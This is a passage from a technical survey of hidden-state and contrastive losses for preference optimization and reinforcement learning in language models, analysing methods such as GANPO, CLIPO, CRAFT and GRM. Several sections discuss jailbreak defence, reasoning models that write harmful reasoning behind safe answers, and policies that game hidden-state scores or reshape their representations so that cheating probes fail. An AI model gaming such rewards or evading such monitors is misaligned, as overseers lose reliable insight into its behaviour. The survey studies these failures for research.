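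| Llama3-8B, SimPO | 48.31% | 50.48% | 2.17 |

The paper's text gives the first length-controlled gain as 1.41 points, but that is the gain in the raw win rate, which rose from 22.76% to 24.17%. Answers stayed about the same length throughout.

All four differences are positive, which is encouraging, but each is small for a test of 805 prompts. They are also much smaller than the gains from changing the output-level loss. Switching from DPO to SimPO without a representation loss raised the win rate by 8.2 points on Gemma and 16.0 on Llama.

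Adding GANPO to DPO lengthens training by only about 4% on Gemma and 5% on Llama, because DPO already runs a reference model. SimPO doesn't, so adding GANPO to it requires running one and lengthens training by 50% on Gemma and 34% on Llama.

Scores on other benchmarks barely changed. The results for Gemma2-2B were:

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | GANPO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46.32 | 48.37 | 48.67 |
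| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.73 | 57.02 | 56.93 |
| ANLI (reasoning) | 47.75 | 47.92 | 48.25 |
| TruthfulQA (factuality) | 53.11 | 55.28 | 55.67 |

None of GANPO's scores differs from DPO's by more than 0.4 points. Neither method did visible damage on these benchmarks, so the results can't show whether GANPO's restraint prevents damage.

### Sampling at high temperature

The evidence that GANPO acts as a stabiliser comes mostly from tests at higher sampling temperatures, which make a language model pick less likely tokens more often. Jiang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 with Gemma2-2B and used Skywork-Reward-V2, a stronger 8B reward model, to judge the answers. GANPO beat DPO across a wide range of temperatures, and its lead widened from a temperature of 1 upward. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20% as the temperature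 rose from 0 to 1, while GANPO's fell less.

This result is more interesting than the win rates, but it has at least two possible explanations. GANPO may have kept the policy's internal computation more stable when an unlikely token appears, as Jiang and colleagues argue. Or it may have made the policy put more probability on its top choices, in which case the same temperature introduces less noise. Comparing the two policies at equal entropy, a measure of how spread out their predictions are, would help distinguish between these explanations.

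Jiang and colleagues also tested the discriminator as a judge by comparing its scores with those of Skywork-Reward-V2 on sampled responses. The correlation was 0.59 at a sampling temperature of 1.5 and 0.52 at 2.0. For a reward model trained from Gemma2-2B on the same preference data, the correlations were 0.14 and −0.50, so at the higher temperature it tended to give higher scores to responses that the stronger Skywork model scored lower.

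At a temperature of 2, much of a small model's output is probably incoherent. A discriminator trained to recognise the hidden states of ordinary responses could detect incoherent text without having learned which of two sensible answers people prefer. The ordinary reward model's training never required it to tell coherent text from incoherent text. The test is therefore evidence that the discriminator can detect incoherent text, and a test at normal temperatures would be more informative about preferences.

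### When the discriminator is too simple

The most informative experiment varies the discriminator while training Gemma2-2B with DPO:

| Discriminator | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 22.76% | 27.79% |
| Fixed squared error | 22.96% | 27.03% |
| Small feed-forward network | 22.66% | 27.52% |
| Transformer | 24.17% | 29.69% |

The fixed squared error, the simplest form of the idea, and the small network both did worse on the length-controlled measure than using no representation loss. Holding the policy's hidden states close to the reference model's was not enough to produce GANPO's gain.

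Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the transformer's ability to evaluate a whole sequence, including relations between distant tokens. It could also arise because squared error pulls each hidden state toward one exact target, whereas a discriminator only pushes the policy's states to resemble the reference model's in general. A third possible source is the preference information in the discriminators, which a fixed distance lacks. The experiment changes only the kind of discriminator, so it can't separate these explanations. Training the transformer discriminators without comparing chosen and rejected responses would isolate the effect of keeping the policy's states close to the reference model's.

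The squared error may also have had the wrong weight. The paper reports a $\lambda$ of 1 for all its experiments, but a squared distance between hidden states can be on a very different scale from a discriminator's loss. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a similar squared error and chose a weight of 0.0001 because even small gradients on hidden states could change behaviour a lot.

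Their method, activation consistency training, makes a model process a prompt with a misleading addition, such as a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak, as the initial model processed the plain prompt. It acts on the hidden states of the tokens with which both prompts end. An output-level alternative trains the model to write the same answer to both prompts. The two did about equally well against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. Against jailbreaks, the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

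| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs only | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The combination did no better than the output-level loss alone, although the two losses changed the model in different ways. In a smaller model, training with the output-level loss even increased the distance between the hidden states that the other loss pulls together. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the output-level gradient outweighed the other one, so weighting the losses differently might help. For now, their results and GANPO's ablation both suggest that adding a plain squared error to an output-level loss does little good.

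### Which method came first

FPO has a better claim than GANPO to being the first latent-space regularization for preference optimization of language models. Jiang and colleagues describe GANPO as the first, using "latent space" to mean hidden states. But FPO appeared more than a year earlier, and its loss penalises differences between the policy's and the reference model's features, which come directly from their hidden states. The GANPO paper doesn't cite FPO. GANPO does appear to be the first to use adversarial discriminators for this purpose, and its ablation supports that part of the method.

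The published win rates don't establish which of the two methods is better. Both papers use a 2B Gemma 2 model and UltraFeedback, but Yin and colleagues started from a base model they had fine-tuned themselves, and Jiang and colleagues from Google's instruction-tuned version. FPO's win rates are also measured against other trained models, while GANPO's are measured against the benchmark's standard answers.

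### What staying close to the reference costs and preserves

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference model is badly misaligned or has defective internal structure, GANPO may keep the policy too close to it and so preserve its flaws. Some training also requires large changes. *DAPO* (2025), a system that trains models to reason at length with reinforcement learning, drops the KL penalty because such a model has to move far from its starting point.

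A better model could supply the target instead. Jiang and colleagues decided against this, partly because a discriminator might learn superficial differences in style between the two models and then give the policy no useful signal. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports consistent gains on instruction following from a related design. It uses a fixed discriminator to compare the policy's sampled responses with responses that experts wrote in advance, and adds the resulting signal to an existing training objective. This suggests that an outside target can work, at least when the discriminator doesn't train alongside the policy.

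Staying close to the reference model should mainly help the policy keep its other abilities, but distance between hidden states seems to be a mediocre predictor of whether it does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. The KL divergence from the original network's outputs, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The change in hidden activations explained only 52% to 55%, and for the same amount of change, forgetting differed between training methods.

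In language models, KL explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop on other tasks, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Neither study tested a learned discriminator, which might measure a more relevant kind of distance.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the source of the training responses mattered more than whether the loss used negative examples. SimPO, trained on responses from other sources, moved about as far from the original model as ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses reached the same performance while moving much less, even without any explicit penalty. FPO and GANPO train on fixed responses, so training the policy on its own responses might limit its drift more than either penalty does.

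## Contrastive terms in reinforcement learning on sampled answers

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own responses rather than on fixed pairs. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a program or another model scores them. Several methods from 2026 add a comparison of hidden states to this training.

### The contrast already inside GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check that a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

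$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, but limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal, as *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) points out.

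GRPO is close to a preference loss. For rewards of 0 and 1, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a sum over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in the group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that when each group has only two answers, the objective resembles the DPO loss, with the policy from just before the update as the reference model.

It also shares with DPO the weakness of measuring how much each answer's probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose an update raises a correct answer's probability from 1% to 1.2% and lowers an incorrect answer's from 10% to 9%. The objective improves, but the policy is still far more likely to write the incorrect answer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives this mismatch from the objective.

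### How a hidden-state score reaches the policy

Let $s_\theta(y)$ be a score that depends on the policy's hidden states for answer $y$. When the policy also writes the answers, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\big]$$

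*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this split for penalties on unwanted concepts. The first part treats the score as a reward, so the policy learns to write high-scoring answers more often. The second part changes the hidden states for an answer the policy has already written, so the same text scores higher.

With fixed preference pairs, the responses don't depend on the policy, so only the second part exists. Sampling adds the first part, which acts on the log-probability of every token, including the word where a good answer and a bad one diverge. A hidden-state score can therefore affect which answers the policy generates, as well as how it distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

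However, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the reasoning in an incorrect answer is sound until the last step, training penalises the sound steps as much as the mistake. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) proposes using distances between hidden states to assign credit more finely.

### CLIPO: correct answers as positives for one another

Cui and colleagues introduced CLIPO in March 2026 to address a different limit of RLVR. An answer that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one. They expect sound solutions to share a common structure and errors to vary from one answer to the next. If so, a correct answer with faulty reasoning should have hidden states less similar to those of the other correct answers.

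Preference pairs supply no natural anchor, but a group of samples does, because any correct answer can serve as the anchor and any other correct answer as its positive. Mean pooling and a linear head give each answer a unit vector $v$. For a correct answer $i$, with $v_+$ for the vector of another correct answer drawn at random, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v_+/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(v_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

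This loss trains the head. The policy receives it as an adjustment to the reward of each correct answer:

$$r_i' = r_i + \max(-0.2\,\mathcal{L}_i,\ -0.5)$$

CLIPO makes this adjustment only in groups with at least two correct answers and at least one incorrect one. The loss is never negative, so the "contrastive reward" is always a deduction. The largest possible deduction leaves a correct answer with a reward of 0.5, which is still higher than that of any incorrect answer.

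GRPO's normalisation also has a large effect on what the deduction can do. If every correct answer loses the same amount, dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages exactly. The term therefore works by shifting credit among the correct answers. Take a group of four in which one of the two correct answers resembles the incorrect ones and loses 0.4, while the other loses 0.1:

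| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with CLIPO | Advantage with CLIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, distinct from the incorrect answers | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Correct, similar to the incorrect answers | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Incorrect (two answers) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

The first correct answer now gets more than twice the push of the second, and little changes for the incorrect ones.

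The term is less useful on easy problems. Other correct answers count as negatives, so with $k$ other correct answers in the group, the loss averaged over the possible positives is at least $\log k$. The deduction reaches its cap of 0.5 when the loss reaches 2.5. When 14 or more of the 16 answers are correct, the average loss is at least $\log 13 \approx 2.56$, and most deductions will hit the cap and no longer distinguish one correct answer from another.

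### CLIPO's gains and how stable they are

Cui and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and tested it on grade-school mathematics and general reasoning. In the second, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 harder problems and tested it on six harder mathematics benchmarks. They added CLIPO to GRPO and to three of its variants:

| Algorithm | First set, alone | First set, with CLIPO | Second set, alone | Second set, with CLIPO |
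|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.13 | 63.26 | 42.25 | 43.60 |
| GSPO | 61.99 | 62.63 | 42.87 | 43.67 |
| DAPO | 62.84 | 62.97 | 42.85 | 44.05 |
| GMPO | 62.11 | 62.76 | 42.93 | 43.76 |

CLIPO raises all eight averages, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The gains are about as large as those from changing the algorithm. Switching from GRPO to DAPO without CLIPO adds 0.71 and 0.60. CLIPO also raises the second average for two other models, from 23.13 to 24.44 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 62.38 to 62.91 for a DeepSeek model that already had extensive reasoning training.

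The size of any one gain is much less certain, because the results have no error bars or repeated runs. The headline score of 63.26 doesn't appear in the paper's temperature sweep for the same experiment, where four settings scored between 62.68 and 62.87. Those scores put the gain over GRPO at 0.55 to 0.74 instead of 1.13. In the second set, the headline score comes from the best of five temperatures.

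The evidence for better generalisation comes from altered versions of GSM8K problems. With GRPO as the base, CLIPO added 0.23 points on the original problems, 0.58 on versions with changed names and numbers, 1.48 on versions with one extra condition and 3.36 on versions with two. However, the score on versions with two extra conditions varied between 49.6 and 54.0 across the temperature sweep, and at a temperature of 0.1 it was lower than GRPO's 50.8.

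On perturbed versions of harder problems, all four algorithms gained 0.5 to 2.9 points with the simple perturbations, but two gained and two lost with the hard perturbations.

The average rose from 42.07 with 8 samples per problem to 43.60 with 16 and 43.80 with 32. However, larger groups of samples should also help plain GRPO, and there is no comparison with GRPO at each size. Drawing a single positive was the best choice in the first set, but in the second it tied with summing over all the correct answers at 43.60. Averaging over them gave 42.67.

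These benchmarks measure only whether final answers are correct, so they don't directly test CLIPO's motivation, which is to reduce how often the policy reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. A more direct test would be to have people or a strong model grade the steps of correct answers from policies trained with and without CLIPO.

### Alignment through a direct gradient

*Right Makes Might* uses the other part of the gradient. Its method, Hidden-Align, takes the last layer's hidden state at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer. It then adds a loss that pulls these states together across the correct answers in a group:

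$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAPO}} + 0.001\,\big(1 - \text{average cosine between correct answers}\big)$$

This is a true representation loss on sampled text. Over eight mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average from 37.4 to 41.2 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0 to 58.2 for the 4B model and from 60.3 to 65.7 for the 14B model. The ablations used the 4B model and four of the benchmarks:

| Added loss | Average |
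|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 41.74 |
| Pull correct answers together | 49.68 |
| Push correct and incorrect answers apart | 41.19 |
| Both of these | 42.30 |
| Push all answers apart | 45.25 |

Adding the separation term removed nearly all of the gain, which is evidence against the most obvious way to apply a chosen-rejected contrast to sampled answers. But pushing all answers apart, roughly the opposite of the recommended loss, also raised the score on all four benchmarks. Part of the improvement may therefore come from something other than agreement among correct answers, or the variation between runs may be large.

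The gain also depends on a narrow choice of settings. Halving the weight to 0.0005 lowered the average to 43.76, and raising the weight to 0.005 lowered the average to 40.43. Moving the loss from layer 36, the last, to layer 32 gave an average of 44.19. When applied at the last token of the answer, the loss did slightly worse than plain DAPO.

*Right Makes Might* attributes the gain to the formation of a single "correct decision" representation. This explanation is incomplete because later tokens don't attend to the last layer's output. The aligned last-layer state directly affects only the prediction of the answer marker, so any effect on the answer itself has to come through lower layers and shared weights. Aligning the next-token scores instead of the hidden states gave no improvement, so the gain is not simply a result of more uniform predictions at that position.

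Both methods learn only from what the policy samples. *CARFT*, an earlier paper by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, also combined contrastive learning with reinforcement learning, but it used annotated reasoning chains in addition to samples.

### CRAFT: a latent score for safe reasoning

The similarly named CRAFT applies the idea to safety. Models that reason at length can write harmful material in their reasoning and then give a safe final answer. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) calls this superficial safety alignment.

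Their first phase builds a score for reasoning from three kinds of example: safe, unsafe, and "rethink", for text that isn't clearly harmful but needs reconsideration. A projection head maps the hidden state at the last reasoning token to a unit vector $z$. Each class has a centre $\mu$, a running average of its vectors. The main loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \eta - z\cdot\mu_{\text{safe}} + z\cdot\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\big) + \gamma\,\big(1 - z\cdot\mu_{\text{rethink}}\big)$$

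As printed, the formula would pull every example toward the safe centre, including the unsafe ones. Presumably the first term changes sign for unsafe examples and the second applies only to "rethink" examples.

An InfoNCE term also pulls together two versions of the same reasoning, such as the original and a paraphrase. A third term trains a small safety head to turn $z$ into a probability $p_z$ that the reasoning is safe. It is unclear from the description whether this phase changes the policy's weights. If, as in GRACE, it changes only the heads, the hidden states stay the same.

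The second phase runs GRPO with a weighted sum of three rewards. With $p_y$ for the probability, according to an external evaluator, that the final answer is safe, they are

$$R_{\text{latent}} = \alpha\cos(z,\mu_{\text{safe}}) - \beta\cos(z,\mu_{\text{unsafe}}) + \gamma\cos(z,\mu_{\text{rethink}})$$

$$R_{\text{text}} = 2p_y - 1, \qquad R_{\text{cons}} = 1 - |p_z - p_y|$$

The consistency reward $R_{\text{cons}}$ targets superficial safety. If the final answer scores 0.95 for safety and the hidden state scores 0.3, the reward is 0.35. If the hidden state scores 0.9 instead, the reward is 0.95. Harmful reasoning followed by a harmful answer would also be consistent, so the method needs the other two rewards.

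### What the theorem rules out

Luo and colleagues prove that a policy can't be a local optimum of the total reward if its latent and text scores differ by more than a small amount on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|p_z - p_y| \le C\epsilon$$

They assume that GRPO reaches a local optimum, that the text evaluator stays fixed, and that small changes in the hidden state cause only small changes in the latent score. They also assume that every policy has a slightly different counterpart with exactly the same outputs and a final latent vector at most $\epsilon$ away.

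The proof is by contradiction. If the two scores of an optimal policy differed by more than the bound, there would be a nearby policy with the same outputs and a latent score closer to the text score. That policy would have the same text reward and a higher consistency reward, so the original policy would not be optimal.

The argument is incomplete because a limit on how fast the latent score can change doesn't guarantee that the score can move in the required direction. The proof also doesn't show that the gain in consistency exceeds a possible loss in $R_{\text{latent}}$. Luo and colleagues nevertheless state the result without these conditions in their conference slides, where they call superficial safety "provably sub-optimal".

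A larger problem is that the nearby policy writes exactly the same text, so the proof removes the disagreement by changing the latent score without making the reasoning safe. A policy that writes harmful reasoning, gives a safe answer and has hidden states that score as safe would satisfy the theorem.

GRPO also may not find the improvement that the proof relies on. If the latent score enters only as a reward, the update depends on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. That gradient is zero in any direction that leaves all the output probabilities unchanged, so GRPO could stop at a policy that the theorem excludes. The theorem is better as a motivation for the consistency term than as a guarantee about trained models.

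### CRAFT's results

Luo and colleagues trained two reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and, to prevent needless refusals, some harmless ones. They tested the models on two sets of adversarial prompts, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The table shows how unsafe the reasoning and the final answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. IPO, the strongest of the six baselines, is a preference-optimization method that replaces unsafe reasoning steps with safer ones.

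| Model and method | JailbreakBench, reasoning | JailbreakBench, answer | StrongREJECT, reasoning | StrongREJECT, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.495 |
| with IPO | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| with CRAFT | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.687 | 0.370 | 0.610 | 0.429 |
| with IPO | 0.197 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 0.071 |
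| with CRAFT | 0.165 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.063 |

CRAFT reduces unsafe reasoning by an average of 82% and unsafe answers by 90% relative to the original models. IPO also achieves most of that reduction, so CRAFT's average lead over IPO is more informative, at 0.022 for the DeepSeek model and 0.031 for Qwen. These are averages over three training runs, which varied little. Average accuracy on mathematics and code also rose, from 0.437 to 0.481 and from 0.569 to 0.602.

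The StrongREJECT score also supplied the text reward during training, which could favour CRAFT. CRAFT kept its lead over IPO on JailbreakBench with Llama Guard as the judge. This check is useful but not fully independent, because Llama Guard was also used to validate the labels for the first phase.

The ablation on Qwen3-4B-Thinking removes one part at a time:

| Version | Average unsafe score |
|---|---|
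| Full CRAFT | 0.099 |
| Without the text reward | 0.279 |
| Without the latent reward | 0.353 |
| Without the consistency reward | 0.371 |
| Without the first phase | 0.423 |
| Original model | 0.524 |

Removing the text reward hurts performance the least, so the hidden-state rewards seem to matter a great deal. However, the version without the first phase uses neither hidden-state reward, so it is ordinary GRPO on the text reward, and it performs surprisingly badly. Its training directly rewards a good StrongREJECT score, yet its final-answer score on that benchmark fell only from 0.429 to 0.312. A better-tuned output-level baseline might narrow the gap considerably.

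### Satisfying the score instead of the goal

Sampling lets the policy improve a hidden-state score without improving its answers, by writing text that scores well for the wrong reason. In CLIPO, for example, the policy can make correct answers more alike by using the same layout and stock phrases, while an unusual but valid solution loses reward. Hidden-Align shows no obvious problem of this kind, since in most settings tested it also raised the chance that at least one of several samples was correct. Cui and colleagues report only single-answer accuracy.

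The policy can also change how it represents the same text, so that the score no longer measures what it used to. Passing gradients through the score directly encourages this. In reinforcement-learning experiments by Fel and colleagues, doing so made a probe much worse at detecting cheating, even when training had suppressed the cheating itself. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect cheating. When the score served only as a reward, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

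Using the score only as a reward doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the policy's hidden states still shift as its weights change. Computing the score from a frozen copy of the starting policy, run on the sampled answers, means that the score can change only if the text does. Fel and colleagues tried this with a reward that discourages harmful output. A fixed direction in the frozen copy's hidden states led to less harmful behaviour than probes that they kept updating, at the same level of usefulness. CLIPO and CRAFT both take their scores from the policy in training, and neither compares this with a frozen copy. Luo and colleagues haven't tested CRAFT against attacks aimed at the latent score.

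## Whether the gains reflect consistency and generalisation

More consistent preferences are only one of many possible causes of a higher benchmark score. A policy might write more appealing answers without getting any better at ranking two answers it has never seen. To judge whether representation losses improve consistency and generalisation, we need to match each kind of test to the claim it can support.

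### Four claims that can come apart

A higher win rate means that judges prefer the policy's own answers to another model's. Correct ranking of held-out pairs means that the policy agrees with annotators about answers that weren't in its training data. For a policy trained with DPO, the natural measure is the share of $N$ unseen pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat r(y_w^i) > \hat r(y_l^i)\big]$$

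Stability means that the ranking stays the same after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as rewording both answers or mislabelling some of the training data. Transfer means that the policy also improves on tasks that the preference data did not cover.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can disagree even within one experiment. FPO ranked slightly more training pairs correctly than SimPO with a KL penalty, but had a slightly lower length-controlled win rate. Stability under rewording can also be misleading on its own. A policy that always prefers the longer answer will rank a pair the same way after most rewordings, so a rewording test should count the pairs that the policy ranks correctly both before and after the change.

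The size of the reward gap is a weaker measure than $A$. Jiang and colleagues plot wider gaps for GANPO than for DPO or SimPO throughout training, but doubling every log-ratio would double the average gap without changing the ranking of any pair.

The main published tests on policies line up with the four claims as follows:

| Claim | Tests |
|---|---|
| Higher win rate | RAHF, FPO, GANPO, Sem-DPO |
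| Correct ranking of pairs | FPO (training pairs) |
| Stability | TI-DPO (wrong labels), CLIPO (altered problems), GRACE (jailbreak prompts) |
| Transfer to other tasks | RAHF, GANPO, TI-DPO, DPO-Kernels, CLIPO, CRAFT |

The stability tests measure different things. Yang and colleagues flipped training labels for TI-DPO, the CLIPO tests altered the problems in the prompts, and the GANPO tests added noise to the policy's own outputs by raising the sampling temperature. Jiang and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out pairs, so it is unclear whether GANPO made the policy's preferences more consistent.

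Held-out accuracy has its own problem, which is that the test labels contain errors too. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65%, and one with 84% scores 67%, so the measured gain is half the true gain.

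Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a model can learn them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average favoured the response that annotators had rejected. They sorted the validation pairs by how strongly the ten models agreed with the annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs at the top of this ranking, in 54.4% of those near zero and in 16.4% of those at the bottom.

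Reward models trained without correcting noisy labels did best on the original validation set, but their accuracy fluctuated a lot on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models had overfitted to that noise. A gain on held-out pairs is therefore more convincing when several annotators agree on the test labels.

### GRM: keeping a reward model able to write

Reward models offer more direct evidence about held-out pairs than policies do, because they are trained to rank pairs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known attempt to improve reward models through their hidden states, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which is designed to preserve what a language model has already learned.

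An ordinary reward model starts as a language model whose output layer gives way to a new reward head with random weights. Early in training, the gradients from this random head can distort useful hidden states. GRM keeps the old output layer next to the new head, and both take the same hidden states as input. The training loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

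The reward loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The text loss raises the probability of the chosen response, so the hidden states must remain useful for predicting text. Only a weak text loss is needed. With the default settings of $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and a chosen response with a log-probability of −100, the gradient of the text loss with respect to that log-probability has a magnitude of only about 0.001.

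Yang and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B on different amounts of data from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They tested them on 8,000 other pairs from the same collection and on two datasets with different kinds of prompts and responses. Each cell gives the accuracy of an ordinary reward model, then GRM's:

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
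|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1% → 69.0% | 65.1% → 71.9% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 68.8% → 71.5% | 70.3% → 78.7% | 69.1% → 73.0% |
| 400,000 | 72.1% → 73.2% | 73.4% → 79.8% | 71.2% → 73.4% |

GRM did better in all nine comparisons, and its largest gains came outside the training distribution, on HHH-Alignment. Results from the smallest training set, with 8,000 pairs, also support the explanation about distorted hidden states. A model with frozen hidden states and a trainable head scored higher than the ordinary reward model on HHH-Alignment, at 68.8%, but lower on pairs from the training collection.

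Averaging three ordinary reward models, a simpler method, achieved part of the gain. With 400,000 training pairs, it scored 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench, where it slightly beat GRM, but it required training three models.

Results on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, were more mixed. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, a version of GRM with a simpler head raised the average score from 68.2% to 78.3%. With Gemma 2B, one variant of GRM lowered it from 64.5% to 61.7%.

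GRM also performed well when Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels. They used the resulting reward models to train policies and to pick the best of many sampled answers, then scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model. Policies trained on ordinary reward models tended to score higher on those models but lower on the gold model. With GRM, the gold score stayed high. The gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, so it is an imperfect substitute for human judges, and random flips are easier to resist than a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers.

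The GRM paper gives little support to a contrastive loss on hidden states, despite its title. GRM's text loss depends only on output probabilities, though it also protects the hidden states. Yang and colleagues also tried replacing it with DPO, which does contrast the two responses. Preserving the hidden states helped much more than adding another contrast. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 70.3% with neither loss, 71.6% with DPO, and 78.7% with the text loss.

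### Reward models with a contrastive loss

Two other studies from 2024 did apply contrastive losses to a reward model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues noticed that the vectors of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily in an ordinary reward model, and hoped that contrastive training would make the model more sensitive to small differences between responses.

The simpler of their two methods, SimCSE, passes the same text through the model twice with different random dropout. The two resulting vectors are the anchor and the positive, and the other texts in the batch are the negatives. The loss never uses the preference label, so chosen and rejected responses move apart because they are different texts, just as two chosen responses do. Another version compares the differences between the chosen and rejected vectors. The second method, SwAV, assigns vectors to clusters and trains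 the model to predict the cluster of one version of a text from another version.

The contrastive reward models gave steadier rewards during reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 slightly preferred the resulting policies. SimCSE applied directly to the responses did best overall. A plot also showed less overlap between chosen and rejected responses, but SimCSE pushes all texts apart, so we would expect less overlap even if the model had learned nothing about preferences. Wang and colleagues describe a sample of 100 prompts for the helpfulness comparisons. The standard error of a win rate near 50% would then be 5 points, which is large relative to a slight preference.

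Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, used the labels. Their loss pulls the hidden state at one token of a chosen response toward the state at a later token of the same response, and pushes a state from the chosen response away from one in the rejected response. With randomly drawn positions $i<j$, $m$ and $n$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = -\log\sigma\big(\cos(h_i^w, h_j^w)\big) - \log\Big(1-\sigma\big(\cos(h_m^w, h_n^l)\big)\Big)$$

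The idea is that an early state should already indicate where the response is heading. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the loss never falls below about 0.63, even with perfect separation. If the two responses open with the same words, the random draw can pick the same position in that opening for both, where their states are identical and training can't separate them.

Nath and colleagues trained a 7B reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. The contrastive loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks related to the training data, and by 0.04 on average over five others. Each problem contributed only one solution, so every comparison was between solutions to different problems. A reward model could therefore do well partly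 by recognising hard problems, on which solutions are more often wrong.

The test on HH-RLHF avoids this problem because it compares two replies to the same prompt. Accuracy on this test rose from 68.2% to 70.5% with Llama 3 8B, which is the clearest evidence among these studies that contrasting chosen and rejected hidden states can improve the ranking of held-out pairs.

In more recent work, the contribution of contrastive terms looks smaller. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) combines the hidden states of three frozen reward models in a small trainable network. One extra loss aligns what the three models have in common, and a contrastive loss groups vectors by which model they came from rather than by whether the response was chosen or rejected. On human preferences from outside the training data, accuracy was 61.53% with neither extra loss, 61.62% with the alignment loss and 61.67% with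 both. The standard deviation over three training runs was about 0.2 points, so the extra losses made no clear difference. Most of the improvement over the individual reward models came from other parts of the design.

Zhang and colleagues also give a reason not to treat accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset as a test of generalisation. When they fine-tuned an existing reward model on data from LM-Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, its accuracy on unseen LM-Arena pairs rose from 60.4% to 66.3%, but its accuracy on pairs from other sources fell from 60.2% to 59.8%.

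### Why a policy may not benefit in the same way

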